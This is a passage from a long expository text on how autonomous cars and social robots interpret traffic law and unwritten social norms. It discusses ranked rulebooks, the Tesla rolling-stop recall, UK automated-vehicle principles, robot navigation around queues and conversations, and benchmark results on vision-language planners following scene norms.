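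For the delivery van, clearance should probably come first, since its driver may step out at any moment. Ranking blockage above everything else, as this small example does, is more doubtful, because it always makes waiting the worst option, even if the van is about to move. A usable rulebook would need another rule that penalizes waiting lightly at first and more heavily as the minutes pass, and it would have to rank avoiding a collision with oncoming traffic above all the other rules.

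The way rules are ranked can lead a car into a higher-speed collision. In another of the tests, two vehicles suddenly appeared ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions were ranked equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the extra distance let the car slow down more before impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the oncoming vehicle there at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues think that national or international regulations should set such priorities after public debate, rather than engineers alone.

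The nuTonomy cars ran on about 15 rules. The company estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. Much of what each rule requires on a given street would still depend on what the car sees.

### Language models and traffic law

Writing formal traffic rules by hand is slow. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found gaps in earlier formal work, some of which lacked concrete rules for overtaking or right-of-way. By the time of *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), researchers had expressed selected German rules for interstates, dual carriageways and intersections in temporal logic. Formal rules also make it possible to check the law for contradictions. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal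 Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining models of several rules and checking whether they conflict.

Large language models have already absorbed a great deal of text about driving, exceptions included, but they also make mistakes. Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, let a language model propose actions and have a separate program check them:

1. Software describes the scene in words, including the road type, the weather and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.
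2. The language model ranks pairs of actions, such as stopping while staying in the lane.
3. The program turns each pair into a temporal-logic formula and joins it to formal traffic rules.
4. It calculates which states the car could reach while satisfying the combined formula and avoiding the predicted positions of everything else. If there are none at some point in the planning period, it rejects the action.
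5. The car carries out the highest-ranked action that passes, or a prepared emergency maneuver if none does.

Lin and colleagues report that the method finds provably safe actions even in dense traffic, and legal ones where possible. The proof assumes accurate predictions of what other road users will do, which is the same kind of assumption as b_max.

In this design, the language model doesn't interpret the law. It might be able to state that a driver may cross the line to get around a stopped van, but unless someone has added that exception to the formal rule, a checker that enforces the rule strictly will reject the maneuver, and the car will wait behind the van.

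Other researchers give language models a larger role. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, includes *TR2MTL*, which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into temporal logic, and a system that retrieves the relevant regulations and has a language model reason about them. Translation could save much of the manual work, but a mistranslated rule is dangerous because the checker would enforce the mistake every time. The model also has to either leave out a phrase like "if necessary" or pick a definition for it, and in both cases a program settles a question that lawmakers had left open.

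### The rolling stop

American drivers often slow to a walking pace at a stop sign, look around and drive on. In 2020 Tesla began to let its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver has to supervise, do the same. According to Tesla's January 2022 recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the feature worked only at all-way stops and only below 5.6 miles per hour. It also required speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less on every road at the junction, good visibility, and no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby. Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

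There are safety arguments for the feature. At 5.6 miles per hour, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 meters per second squared stops in about two meters. Driving as people expect also improves safety, since a driver behind may not be ready for a full stop at an empty junction. But all of the feature's conditions depended on the car perceiving the scene correctly, and a full stop gives the car, or the person supervising it, another second or two to notice a cyclist the car missed.

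Hardly anyone demands that others roll through stop signs, and police fine drivers who do, so the habit is common but not a norm in Malle and colleagues' sense. A system trained to imitate ordinary driving would learn the wrong behavior anyway, because recordings show what drivers did and only rarely how anyone reacted.

Censi and colleagues would let cars learn some settings from data, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, while keeping the safety rules fixed as the highest priority. A stop sign could be handled similarly, with a rule that scores the lowest speed the car reaches before the line. A rolling stop would then be a small violation, which a more important goal, such as avoiding a truck coming up too fast behind, might justify. At an empty junction, the only competing goal is saving time. Tesla's rolling-stop feature in effect ranked saving time above stopping fully,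 whereas a rulebook that ranked traffic law above progress would have made the car stop.

### Roads that suggest a speed

Drivers also choose their speed based on how the road looks. In the 1995 paper *Self-explaining roads*, the Dutch researchers Jan Theeuwes and Hans Godthelp argued that a road's appearance should lead drivers to behave correctly on it. A narrow street with brick paving and trees close to the curb suggests a low speed without a sign, while a wide, straight road with smooth asphalt suggests a high speed even if the limit is low.

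Samuel Charlton and colleagues tested the idea in part of Auckland in a study published in 2010. On local streets, the designers removed the painted lines and added plants and islands that shortened the view ahead. They gave busier collector roads clearer markings and cycle lanes so that the two kinds of road looked different. Three months later, speeds had fallen significantly on the local streets and become more uniform on both kinds of road. The study included a matched area without the changes, so a general slowdown is unlikely to explain the results. But the islands may also have slowed cars physically, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of appearance.

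Rows of trees along a street can make human drivers feel they are going too fast, but they have no effect on a driverless car that takes its speed from a map of legal limits. The car may drive at the full limit down a street where residents have come to expect much lower speeds. Training it on the speeds people choose on each kind of street would recover much of what the design conveys, but the car would also learn to speed on wide roads with low limits. It should therefore use the lower of the learned speed and the legal limit. Removing lane markings to slow drivers may even make matters worse for a car that uses the markings to find its lane.

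The right speed for a street can also change within an hour. At half past three, when school has just let out, a careful driver goes slower than the posted speed and slower than the speed they would choose from the trees alone.

### A careful and competent driver

British law includes this kind of judgment in its standard for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on May 20, 2024, the government may authorize a vehicle to drive itself only if the vehicle can do so safely and legally. The Act requires a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026).

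The draft doesn't define the phrase. The government asked for evidence in 2025, but no clear definition emerged, and people in its public workshops found the words somewhat ambiguous. But they could readily describe how a careful driver behaves, so the draft lists behaviors in ten principles. Among other things, vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, behave predictably, and respond to instructions from emergency services and other officials. The standard is higher than that of an average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

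Some respondents wanted a numerical target, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions. The government decided against it, partly because small early deployments would not produce enough data to show whether a vehicle had met the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had made a similar point. They estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and that a company would have to drive a car some 30 billion miles to show statistically that it is a thousand times safer. The company would have to repeat the test after each change to the planning software.

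Under one of the draft's principles, if a company compares its vehicle with human drivers or trains it on their data, those drivers should be unimpaired, undistracted and rule-following. The company therefore couldn't justify a rolling stop by saying that it is common practice. But the draft doesn't rank its principles or say what to do when following the law conflicts with behaving as others expect, so on this point it offers less than Censi and colleagues asked of regulators.

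The consultation closed on September 9, 2026 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*). ITS UK, a transport-technology industry group, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The Institute of the Motor Industry objected that the draft sets no requirements for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026). Members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles on November 25, and the principles were still a draft at the end of the month.

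In the meantime, British officials have adapted the driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles in pilot projects. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner. An examiner who watches a car pass a stopped van can judge whether the car waited long enough without first defining "long enough". But an examiner sees only the vans on the route that day, whereas a formal rule can be checked against thousands of simulated ones.

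## Queues, corridors and doorways: rules that no sign states

A robot in a hospital corridor has to follow customs that people seldom write down, whereas drivers can look up what a solid white line means. Researchers use the term social navigation for robot movement among people that respects their comfort and expectations as well as avoiding collisions. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, give examples of what such a robot has to know, including how closely it can pass someone and how to yield in a tight space.

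Some of the rules come from the layout. A rope line shows where to wait, and a door wide enough for one person makes people take turns. Other rules depend on who is there. When two people are talking across a corridor, others are expected not to walk between them until they leave. Shared customs, such as which side to pass on, aren't visible in the building. A designer can put a rope line on the robot's map in advance, but the robot has to detect a conversation within a second or two, and it should know the local custom before it meets anyone.

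### The space around people and between them

In 1966 the anthropologist Edward T. Hall described the distances people keep from one another: up to about 45 centimeters for intimates, 1.2 meters for friends, 3.7 meters for acquaintances and business, and farther for public occasions such as lectures. Hall had mostly studied middle-class Americans from the Northeast and warned against applying the figures to everyone.

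Roboticists use such zones but disagree about their size. Wasik and colleagues' escort robots treated coming within 1.0 meter of an adult as an intrusion, while *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counts a violation only within 25 centimeters. The tasks probably explain some of the difference, since an escort robot stays near people for minutes and a passing robot for only a second.

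People also claim space together. In the 1970s Adam Kendon, who studied face-to-face interaction, observed that people in conversation stand around a shared space that each can reach directly, an arrangement he called an F-formation. Outsiders usually walk around this space even when it is wide enough to walk through, and a newcomer who wants to join waits at the edge until the others make room.

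A planner can represent both kinds of space as costs. One simple version scores a path τ as

J(τ) = L + w_p · Σ exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²) + w_g · G

and picks the path with the lowest score. L is the length of the path in meters, dᵢ is the closest it comes to person i, and G is how many meters of it run through a group's shared space. σ determines how quickly discomfort fades with distance, and the weights w_p and w_g convert discomfort into meters of detour. Suppose σ = 0.6, w_p = 2 and w_g = 3, and two people are talking in a lobby, 1.6 meters apart. The robot can drive between them or go around.

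| | Between them | Around them |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 8 m | 10 m |
| Closest distance | 0.8 m to each | 1.5 m to one, 3.1 m to the other |
| Personal-space cost | 1.64 | 0.09 |
| Distance through the shared space | 1 m | 0 m |
| Total without the group term | 9.64 | 10.09 |
| Total with the group term | 12.64 | 10.09 |

If the planner counts only personal space, the robot drives through the conversation, because the detour gets a higher penalty than coming fairly close to two people. Adding the group term makes the robot take the detour. If the same two people stood back to back, waiting for different elevators, G would be zero and driving between them would be fine. The result also depends on the weights. With these weights, the robot would interrupt the conversation if the way around were 14 meters long, and nothing in the lobby determines whether it should.

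Recognizing a group can be harder than avoiding it. Fang and colleagues tested several planners in four staged scenes, including one where a photographer faced a person posing and the space between them was off limits. A planner that predicts how groups move failed in all four scenes because it misidentified the groups, particularly when people who belonged together stood apart. Avoiding groups also doesn't help when the danger concerns one person. In another scene, where someone was cleaning a glass wall from a ladder, a planner that used a vision-language model to find groups had none to avoid and spent an average of eight seconds in the area where the cleaner might have fallen.

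### Forces, freezing and giving way

The physicists Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár proposed in 1995 that pedestrians move as if forces were acting on them. In a simple form of this social force model, a walker's acceleration is

dv/dt = (v₀ − v) / T + Σ A · exp(−dᵢ / B) · nᵢ

Here v₀ is the walker's preferred velocity, T is roughly how long they take to return to it, and dᵢ is the distance to another person or a wall. Each person or wall pushes the walker directly away, in direction nᵢ, with a force of strength A at contact that fades over a distance B. Simulated crowds that follow such equations sort themselves into lanes. At a narrow door, people from the two sides pass through in alternating bursts, although the equations contain no rule about taking turns. We may therefore not need a norm to explain some of the order at a doorway.

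A robot can steer by the same equation, but the forces are the same whether a person is waiting in line or just happens to be standing there. Robots and people also commonly approach each other along exactly the same line. The force then points straight back, so it doesn't determine which side the robot should pass on.

Planners that predict where each person will go and then avoid those places can get stuck in another way. Suppose someone walks down the middle of a corridor 2.5 meters wide. Their body takes up half a meter, which leaves a meter on each side for a robot that needs half a meter. If the area where the person might be widens by 0.3 meters on each side every second, both gaps are too narrow after 1.7 seconds. A robot that plans three seconds ahead finds no safe path and stops. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot problem" in 2010.

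Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts of each individual would not solve it. A dense crowd may have no gap for the robot even if it knows exactly where everyone intends to walk, because gaps open as people make room for one another. Their method therefore predicts all the paths together:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ · p(robot's path) · p(path 1) · … · p(path n)

The separate probabilities are higher for paths that suit each person or the robot individually. The factor ψ is close to zero for combinations of paths in which any two come too near each other. In the most probable combination, everyone typically shifts a little, and the robot follows its own path from that combination. Trautman, Krause and colleagues later tested this approach in 488 runs through real crowds. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version that did.

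This works only if people cooperate, and it can leave most of the effort to them. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) found that a robot meeting people head-on in a hallway did 9 to 23 percent of the avoiding, depending on its program. The robot's slow speed probably explains part of this, but a robot that relies on people to step aside may still be efficient mainly because they are patient.

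Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, simulated a robot that could use a light to ask pedestrians at a corridor junction to make way. In 100 crossings, it succeeded 63 percent of the time when it signaled and 84 percent when it didn't, which makes the signal look harmful. But the robot signaled only when the gap ahead was small, often because of suitcases, which couldn't move aside. Once the researchers accounted for the suitcases, they found that the signal helped. They had programmed the simulated pedestrians to obey it, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would respond. But it shows how a robot that learned from its own records could wrongly stop signaling.

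### What demonstrations teach

Designers can also record people steering robots through crowds and train a model to imitate them. Nobody has to put the rules into words, but the model may copy the movements without learning what they depend on. In tests by Fang and colleagues, ViNT, a navigation model trained partly on such recordings, often drove straight toward its goal, even when this took it close to a ladder or between people who were talking.

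In *SocialNav*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) added training data in stages, which helps show what demonstrations contribute. They tested their model on a simulated four-legged robot in digital copies of real parks, streets, offices and a campus. The compliance score is the share of a trip's distance within acceptable areas, such as sidewalks but not lawns, and failed trips score zero. The last column shows compliance on completed trips, which is the average score divided by the completion rate.

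| Training | Trips completed | Compliance, all trips | Compliance, completed trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings from real robots | 65.0% | 58.0% | 89% |
| Plus internet videos | 76.7% | 62.9% | 82% |
| Plus simulated trips | 82.2% | 69.8% | 85% |
| Plus labeled images and explanations | 84.4% | 78.2% | 93% |
| Plus rewards for acceptable routes | 86.1% | 82.5% | 96% |

After training on internet videos of people exploring cities, the robot reached its goal more often, but a smaller share of each completed trip was acceptable. The additional trips may have been harder, so the robot didn't necessarily learn bad habits from the videos. The largest gain in compliance came with a dataset that included 1.2 million images in which people had outlined the areas where walking is acceptable. In the last step, the designers also rewarded the robot for keeping clear of areas outside the outlines.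 Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from people giving the model the rule through outlines and rewards rather than words.

The score also covers only rules that come from the layout, so a robot could get a perfect score while pushing through a line of people on a sidewalk. Guo and colleagues mention conventions that depend on context as future work.

### Letting a model choose the path

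Fang and colleagues use a vision-language model to judge the social situation and leave the geometry to other software:

1. The software detects people, predicts their movements over the next 2.4 seconds and adds the predictions to a map of obstacles.
2. It plans several collision-free paths, keeps three to six that differ clearly, and draws them with numbers on the camera image.
3. The vision-language model describes each path in a sentence, chooses one and gives a reason.
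4. By then people have moved, so the robot follows whichever of its newest paths is closest to the chosen one. A faster program adjusts its speed and direction to avoid collisions.

GPT-4o, a large model from 2024, chose well but too slowly, so the researchers trained a smaller model to imitate its choices on 4,851 images. In three trials of each staged scene, the robot never entered the space it was supposed to leave free. Each of the five other systems entered that space in at least one scene.

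These results come from twelve trials in which people stood or walked as instructed. Fang and colleagues describe three limitations of their system. The model receives only the current image, so it can miss the part of a long queue that lies outside the picture. When several activities happen at once, it may not identify the most important one. It can also choose only from the paths the planner generates. In a separate test, predicting 2.4 seconds ahead reduced the share of the planner's initial paths that cut through a group from 39 percent, with no prediction, to 9 percent.

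### Which side to pass on

A custom of keeping to one side determines which way to move in a head-on encounter, which the social force model leaves open. Like the side of the road people drive on, it is a convention that a robot can't work out for itself, but it is easy to program. *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct* (Chu, 2017) describes an MIT robot that followed the American codes of keeping right and passing on the left. *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, by Ikeda, Higger and colleagues, uses a small table of penalties for the planner, with lower penalties for steps toward the right side of a hallway.

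Ikeda and colleagues then showed 166 people videos of a robot meeting someone in a hallway. In one video the robot kept right, moved slowly and pointed with its arm to where it was going. Each of the other videos left out one of these behaviors. Viewers preferred the combination, and keeping right had the greatest effect. When the robot didn't keep right, though, it went down the middle of a hallway only 1.5 meters wide, so viewers may have minded that it was in the way as much as that it broke a custom.

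In September 2026, Goyal and colleagues reported an experiment in which 45 participants walked back and forth along a hallway two meters wide while a robot came the other way. Each participant met five versions of the robot. For each encounter, the researchers measured how long before the closest point the person and robot settled on courses that would take them past each other at least 0.8 meters apart.

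| What the robot's motion signaled | Time settled before passing | Competence rating, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Its destination | 0.08 s | 4.62 |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 5.05 |
| A side assigned at random | 1.22 s | 5.05 |
| The side the person seemed less likely to take | 1.16 s | 5.66 |
| The side already emerging from both their movements | 1.63 s | 5.75 |

In 69 percent of encounters, the two passed on the customary side, but following this convention was not associated with better performance. The two versions that signaled no side left the choice to the person. They passed on the customary side 81 and 76 percent of the time, but only settled on it at the last moment. The version with a randomly assigned side went against the custom in about half of its encounters, yet it settled them roughly a second earlier and let people walk more smoothly.

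Early signaling alone didn't raise the robot's competence rating, since the random version scored the same as the version that signaled nothing. Ratings rose only when the robot also adapted to the person. The convention therefore seems useful as a default until the robot has some evidence of where a person is heading, but it is a poor reason to insist on the right-hand side once someone has started toward that side. Goyal and colleagues didn't vary custom and signaling independently. Their robot also moved at less than a third of the participants' walking speed, so a faster one might get different results.

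The robots gave these signals only by how they moved. For three of the versions, the planner estimated how strongly a pedestrian would believe that the robot intended g, such as passing on the right:

P(g) = exp(−C_g / λ) / Σ exp(−C_h / λ), summed over every possible intention h

C_g can be the remaining distance to a point representing that intention, and λ is larger for a less attentive pedestrian. Suppose the robot has turned so that the right-hand point is 20 centimeters nearer than the left-hand one. With λ = 0.1, the pedestrian is 88 percent sure that the robot will pass on the right. With λ = 0.5, they are only 60 percent sure, and the robot has to veer much farther to be equally clear. The planner rewards high values of P, especially early in the encounter.

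In a second experiment, another 45 participants listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. They rated the robots about equally, but the version that reinforced the emerging side still settled encounters 2.35 seconds in advance, compared with 0.81 seconds for the version without signals. People apparently respond to a robot's movements even when they pay it little attention.

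### Customs in four countries

ACME, a dataset by Marpally and colleagues, helps show how such customs differ between places. It includes 43.5 hours of pedestrians filmed from above in four countries. People mostly passed on the right in the United States and Germany and on the left in Japan and Singapore, matching the side on which each country drives. The tendency was weaker in Japan and Singapore, especially in narrow corridors. In crowded places there, people often formed lanes and followed one another closely. A robot that always kept left in a narrow corridor in Singapore would be stricter than many of the people around it.

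In open areas, people in all four countries kept similar distances in front of them, slightly shorter in Germany and slightly longer in the United States. They left less room at their sides in corridors than in open areas. These distances are averages of how close people came to each other, which may differ from how close they like to be.

Culture is also hard to separate from location in these data. All the sites were university campuses except one, a science museum in Japan. Visitors there walked slowly, as people looking at exhibits do anywhere. A designer could use the dataset to choose a starting side for a robot in Germany, but it does not show that Japanese people generally walk slowly.

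### Joining a line

In a queue, the counter shows where the line begins, people's positions show where it runs, and custom obliges a newcomer to go to the end. Nakauchi and Simmons (2000), in *A Social Robot that Stands in Line*, described a robot that could stand in line to buy a cup of coffee. They measured how much personal space people keep in a line and used the measurements to model what a line looks like. The robot recognized lines with stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two views of the same scene.

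A robot can find the end of a queue by starting at the counter and linking each person to the next one behind. Suppose it links people who are less than 1.2 meters apart, and customers stand 0.7, 1.6, 2.4 and 4.2 meters from the counter. The first three form a chain. The fourth, 1.8 meters behind the third, may be in line and leaving room for people to cross, or he may be waiting for a friend. A longer limit would include him, but also people who are just passing. The direction he faces is some evidence, though people in line often turn around to talk. A person who wasn't sure would ask, "Are you in line?", and a robot with a speaker can do the same.

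Some queues have no visible order. In Spain, a customer entering a busy shop may ask who is last and then stand anywhere, remembering only whom to follow. Where people take numbered tickets, they are served in number order wherever they stand. A robot that looks for a row of people in such places will find none and may go straight to the counter.

Once in line, the robot has to keep its place. If it stays too far back, a newcomer may mistake the gap for the end of the line and step in. If it moves up as soon as the customer ahead goes to get a napkin, it takes a place that most people would have held for that customer. Politely letting someone in ahead of it can also be unfair, because everyone behind the robot then has to wait longer.

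Recent work has concentrated on getting robots past queues. In one of Fang and colleagues' scenes, the robot had to reach a goal beyond several people waiting at a vending machine without cutting through their line. The planner that misidentified groups spent an average of 20 of its 47 seconds inside the line. ViNT tried to go around and got stuck against a wall. Fang and colleagues' own robot went around successfully, but it could choose only from paths that led toward its goal. No robot in the test had to find the end of the line and wait there, as the coffee robot had done. The queue label in ACME likewise marks recordings of a robot crossing a line of people, not waiting in it.

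A robot can also keep queueing when it should stop. Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, give the example of a grocery store that loses power, where someone who keeps waiting in line is "not compliant but oblivious". The customers may not move for the first few seconds, so a program that recognizes lines by their geometry would keep the robot in line.

The line set the order in which people were served, and the service has now stopped. A robot that represented this purpose could also handle variations of the case. If the cashier starts taking cash by hand, the order matters again. If the lights flicker and come back on, a robot that left would have lost its place for nothing. During a fire alarm, the robot should leave the line even if the cashier is still working.

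Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot can't learn such purposes from approval and disapproval alone. If people scold it for cutting in and never for waiting, it learns to wait but not why. They recommend combining learning from data with common-sense inference about what a norm is for. Their argument applies most clearly to systems trained only on rewards. A vision-language model has been trained on many descriptions of queues and power cuts and could probably explain why the line no longer matters, but a robot using the model might still stay in line.

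### The clinic on a Sunday

Suppose the delivery robot's operator maps the clinic on a Sunday, when nobody is there. The map shows how wide the corridors are, where people will have to go in single file and which desk a line is likely to start from. The operator can also infer a few rules of conduct from it, such as that passengers should leave a small elevator before others enter, because otherwise there is no room. But the map can't show where Monday's line will end or whether two nurses standing by a window are talking to each other. It shows which side to pass on only if someone has painted arrows on the floor.

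The layout also shows where people may be out of view. For part of ACME, operators steered robots that could play recorded phrases. They played "Attention! Robot here" at places such as doorways and blind corners, and asked people to let the robot through when a crowd blocked the way. Operators of a 40-centimeter-tall robot played this warning in a wider range of conditions than operators of a 1.33-meter-tall robot, probably because people overlook a small machine more easily.

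For movement among people, however, the room seems to provide the smaller part of the guidance. Goyal and colleagues' hallway had the same walls in every trial, but the time by which encounters settled ranged from less than 0.1 to 1.6 seconds, depending on how the robot moved and responded. At ACME's sites, walking speeds were similar in corridors and open areas within each site but differed between sites. This suggests that who is walking there, and why, matters more than the shape of the space, although the sites differed in too many ways to prove it.

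The operator can therefore enter the local passing side as a setting and mark narrow places on the map, but the robot has to find the end of a queue with its cameras. In an empty corridor, the map and the setting are probably enough until the robot meets someone.

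## How often current models follow the rules that a scene implies

A robot that can detect the end of a line may still drive straight to the counter. *NormAct*, the benchmark that tests applying a norm separately from explaining it, measures how often this kind of failure occurs. Its results are relevant mainly to the second premise, that machines can perceive and interpret what a place conveys, and partly to the fifth, that they are disposed to comply.

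### Eleven errands

The researchers built 550 scenes in a simulator, 50 for each of eleven errands. In one errand, the planner has to fetch a toy bear from a pickup point where other people are waiting. In others, it has to reach a trash bin across a road with a crosswalk, eat some bread, or help a friend find a ball lying in someone else's open bedroom. The planner can do each errand acceptably or unacceptably, and the instruction includes only the goal.

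The planner is a vision-language model. It receives a first-person picture, a second picture with the objects numbered, the goal, and a list of possible actions, such as moving to an object, speaking to someone or resting. It outputs a sequence of actions, which the simulator carries out, for up to three rounds. The researchers score separately whether the plan reached the goal and whether it broke the norm. Writing about politeness earns no credit unless the actions are polite. For every scene, the researchers confirmed that at least one plan reaches the goal without breaking the norm.

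The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, each under three conditions, with 1,650 trials per condition. In the first, the planner received only the goal. In the second, it received the same scene with a general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules". In the third, it received the rule itself, such as to use the crosswalk.

| Share of all trials | Goal only | With a general reminder | With the rule stated |
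|---|---|---|---|
| Norm followed | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| Norm followed and goal reached | 20.3% | 34.5% | 50.6% |
| Norm followed but goal missed | 4.4% | 9.4% | 13.2% |

When given only the goal, the planners reached it in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the norm in 24.7 percent. In 779 of 1,650 trials, nearly half, they reached the goal but broke the norm. A general reminder raised compliance by 19.2 percentage points, and stating the rule raised it by another 19.9. Even when given the rule, the planners broke the norm in 36.2 percent of trials.

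A planner reminded to follow traffic rules still has to find the crosswalk in the picture and know what it is for. The 19.2 points therefore suggest that the planners could often interpret a scene but didn't do so unasked, and that the second premise holds more often than the unprompted score implies. However, the reminder does narrow the search, because few things in a picture of a road are candidates for a traffic rule. An operator who can name the right category in advance has already done part of the interpreting.

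Some of the unprompted compliance may also be accidental. In one scenario, the planner is thirsty at a friend's house and follows the norm as long as it doesn't help itself to a drink. It complied in 56 percent of trials, but it also asked for a drink in only 34 percent. In the other 22 percent it neither took anything nor asked, which looks more like a failed plan than an attempt to follow the norm.

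### When the errand is already finished

Compliance varied widely between errands, and more explicit guidance didn't always help.

| Errand and norm | Goal only | With a general reminder | With the rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the bread, and wash the bowl | 0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Mop the floor, and put the mop back | 0% | 10.7% | 50.0% |
| Find the ball, but stay out of the bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
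| Pick up the toy, but wait in line | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Reach the trash bin, but use the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Take the toy, but first speak to the person in the way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |

Without a cue, the planners ate the bread in 65 percent of trials and mopped the floor in 63 percent, but they never washed the bowl or put the mop back. Timing is a more likely explanation than a lack of exposure to the idea of washing up, because both norms apply after the planner has reached its goal. The trial ends after the first round in which the planner judges the task complete, so a planner that takes "eat the bread" literally will stop with the dirty bowl still on the table. The same problem arises with turning off the faucet after washing one's hands. On these three errands, unprompted compliance averaged 7 percent, compared with 31 percent on the other eight.

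An operator could probably prevent many of these failures with one standing instruction to leave a place as the robot found it. A robot might even infer this rule from the scene, as in Shah and colleagues' work on the unbroken vase, because a mop in its usual corner is also evidence of what people want. The instruction would not help with the open bedroom, where the norm applies before the planner gets to the ball.

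A zero may not always reflect bad behavior. A guest might wash the bowl, leave it in the sink or just offer to help, and customers at a café leave it on the table. The friend who lost the ball might expect a helper to walk through an open door. *NormAct* includes a correct plan for each scene but no human scores, so it is unclear how many people would have washed the bowl.

Stating the crosswalk rule made almost no difference, so not knowing it can't have been the main obstacle. The planner moves by naming an object to go to, so it probably had to name the crosswalk first and then the bin. Many plans may have named only the bin.

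### Facts that someone chose to mention

The researchers also gave Gemini 3 Pro three other kinds of help. People described the relevant facts of each scene without stating the norm, for example that several people were already standing in an ordered line. A search program supplied five entries from NormBank, a database of more than 150,000 norms for everyday situations. Finally, a small vision-language model called NormPredictor generated a short cue from each scene. The researchers had trained it on 1,100 synthetic pictures of the same eleven errands.

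| Help for Gemini 3 Pro | Norm followed | Share of the gap closed | Norm followed and goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 0% | 19.5% |
| General norms from the database | 24.5% | 6% | 23.1% |
| General reminder | 43.5% | 45% | 43.5% |
| Cue from NormPredictor | 50.2% | 59% | 46.0% |
| Relevant facts, described by people | 67.1% | 93% | 50.2% |
| The rule | 70.4% | 100% | 59.6% |

The gap here is the difference in compliance between no help and the stated rule, so for the described facts the share is

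(67.1 − 21.6) / (70.4 − 21.6) = 0.93

This evidence suggests that Gemini 3 Pro overlooked information that was in the picture. When the text mentioned a line of people, the model usually responded appropriately. Giving it general norms hardly helped, perhaps because it had already learned them.

But the people who chose which facts to describe already knew the norm. If a host remarks that the water is still running, a guest turns off the tap, because the host must have had a reason to mention it. People reason in much the same way about a broom that someone has laid across a doorway. A model trained on human writing could easily make this inference too, and would then be responding to the hint as much as to the scene. Some descriptions did more than hint, such as the one for the bedroom, which added, "You need to consider whether you should enter". That comes close to stating the norm.

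A fairer test would use descriptions by someone who didn't know the norm and only listed what was there. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) comes close. It has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about first-person videos of everyday life. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model has to choose the most appropriate of five actions and then the best reason for it. Models answered using the video, another model's written description of the scene, or neither.

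GPT-4o chose both the right action and the right reason 17.7 percent of the time with neither a description of the scene nor the video, 21.0 percent with the description and 39.8 percent with the video. The description therefore gave only 15 percent of the improvement that the video gave. For Gemini 1.5 Pro it gave 39 percent. The descriptions apparently covered the scene in general, so these results suggest that much of the benefit in *NormAct* came from selecting which facts to include. However, both models are now old, and in the same test o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, rose from 15.0 to 41.5 percent with the descriptions alone.

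The best model in the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7 percent when given the video, while people scored 92.4 percent. The test somewhat favors people, because Rezaei and colleagues removed questions that models could answer without the video, and people checked that the remaining ones had clear answers. In a sample of 100 questions, the researchers attributed more than 70 percent of the models' errors to poor reasoning about norms and less than 25 percent to misperceiving the video.

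A model can thus detect a running faucet and still fail to treat it as relevant to what it should do next. A description that mentions the faucet helps such a model, and would also help one that hadn't detected the faucet. The difference matters to designers because a better camera or image model would fix only the failure to detect it.

*NormAct*'s database result also doesn't settle whether retrieval helps in general, because the researchers didn't check whether the five norms were relevant to the scene. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-4o look up the five most similar cases in their collection, along with the answers, and its score on new questions rose from 39.8 to 49.2 percent. Five random cases raised it to only 41.3 percent. A similar case shows how a norm applies to particular facts, which the model has to work out for itself when given only a general norm.

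NormPredictor's cues identified the right norm in 67 percent of scenes, so a machine can extract much of this information from a picture, at least when it has trained on the same eleven errands and the possible norms are known in advance. When NormPredictor received only the goal, Gemini 3 Pro still followed the norm in 36.7 percent of trials, so about half of the gain in compliance did not depend on the picture. But Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in only 31.6 percent of these trials, compared with 74.2 percent when NormPredictor also received the picture.

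### Who is yielding to whom

When people are moving, a robot has to interpret a situation that changes within seconds. Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav-SUB*, took 60 short clips from robots that people had steered around a university campus, with six or seven pedestrians in an average clip. They asked 4,968 questions, such as whether a pedestrian was in the robot's way or whether the robot was yielding to them. Many of these questions have no certain answer, so at least five people answered each one. The score over N questions is

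(1/N) Σ (people who gave the same answer / people who answered)

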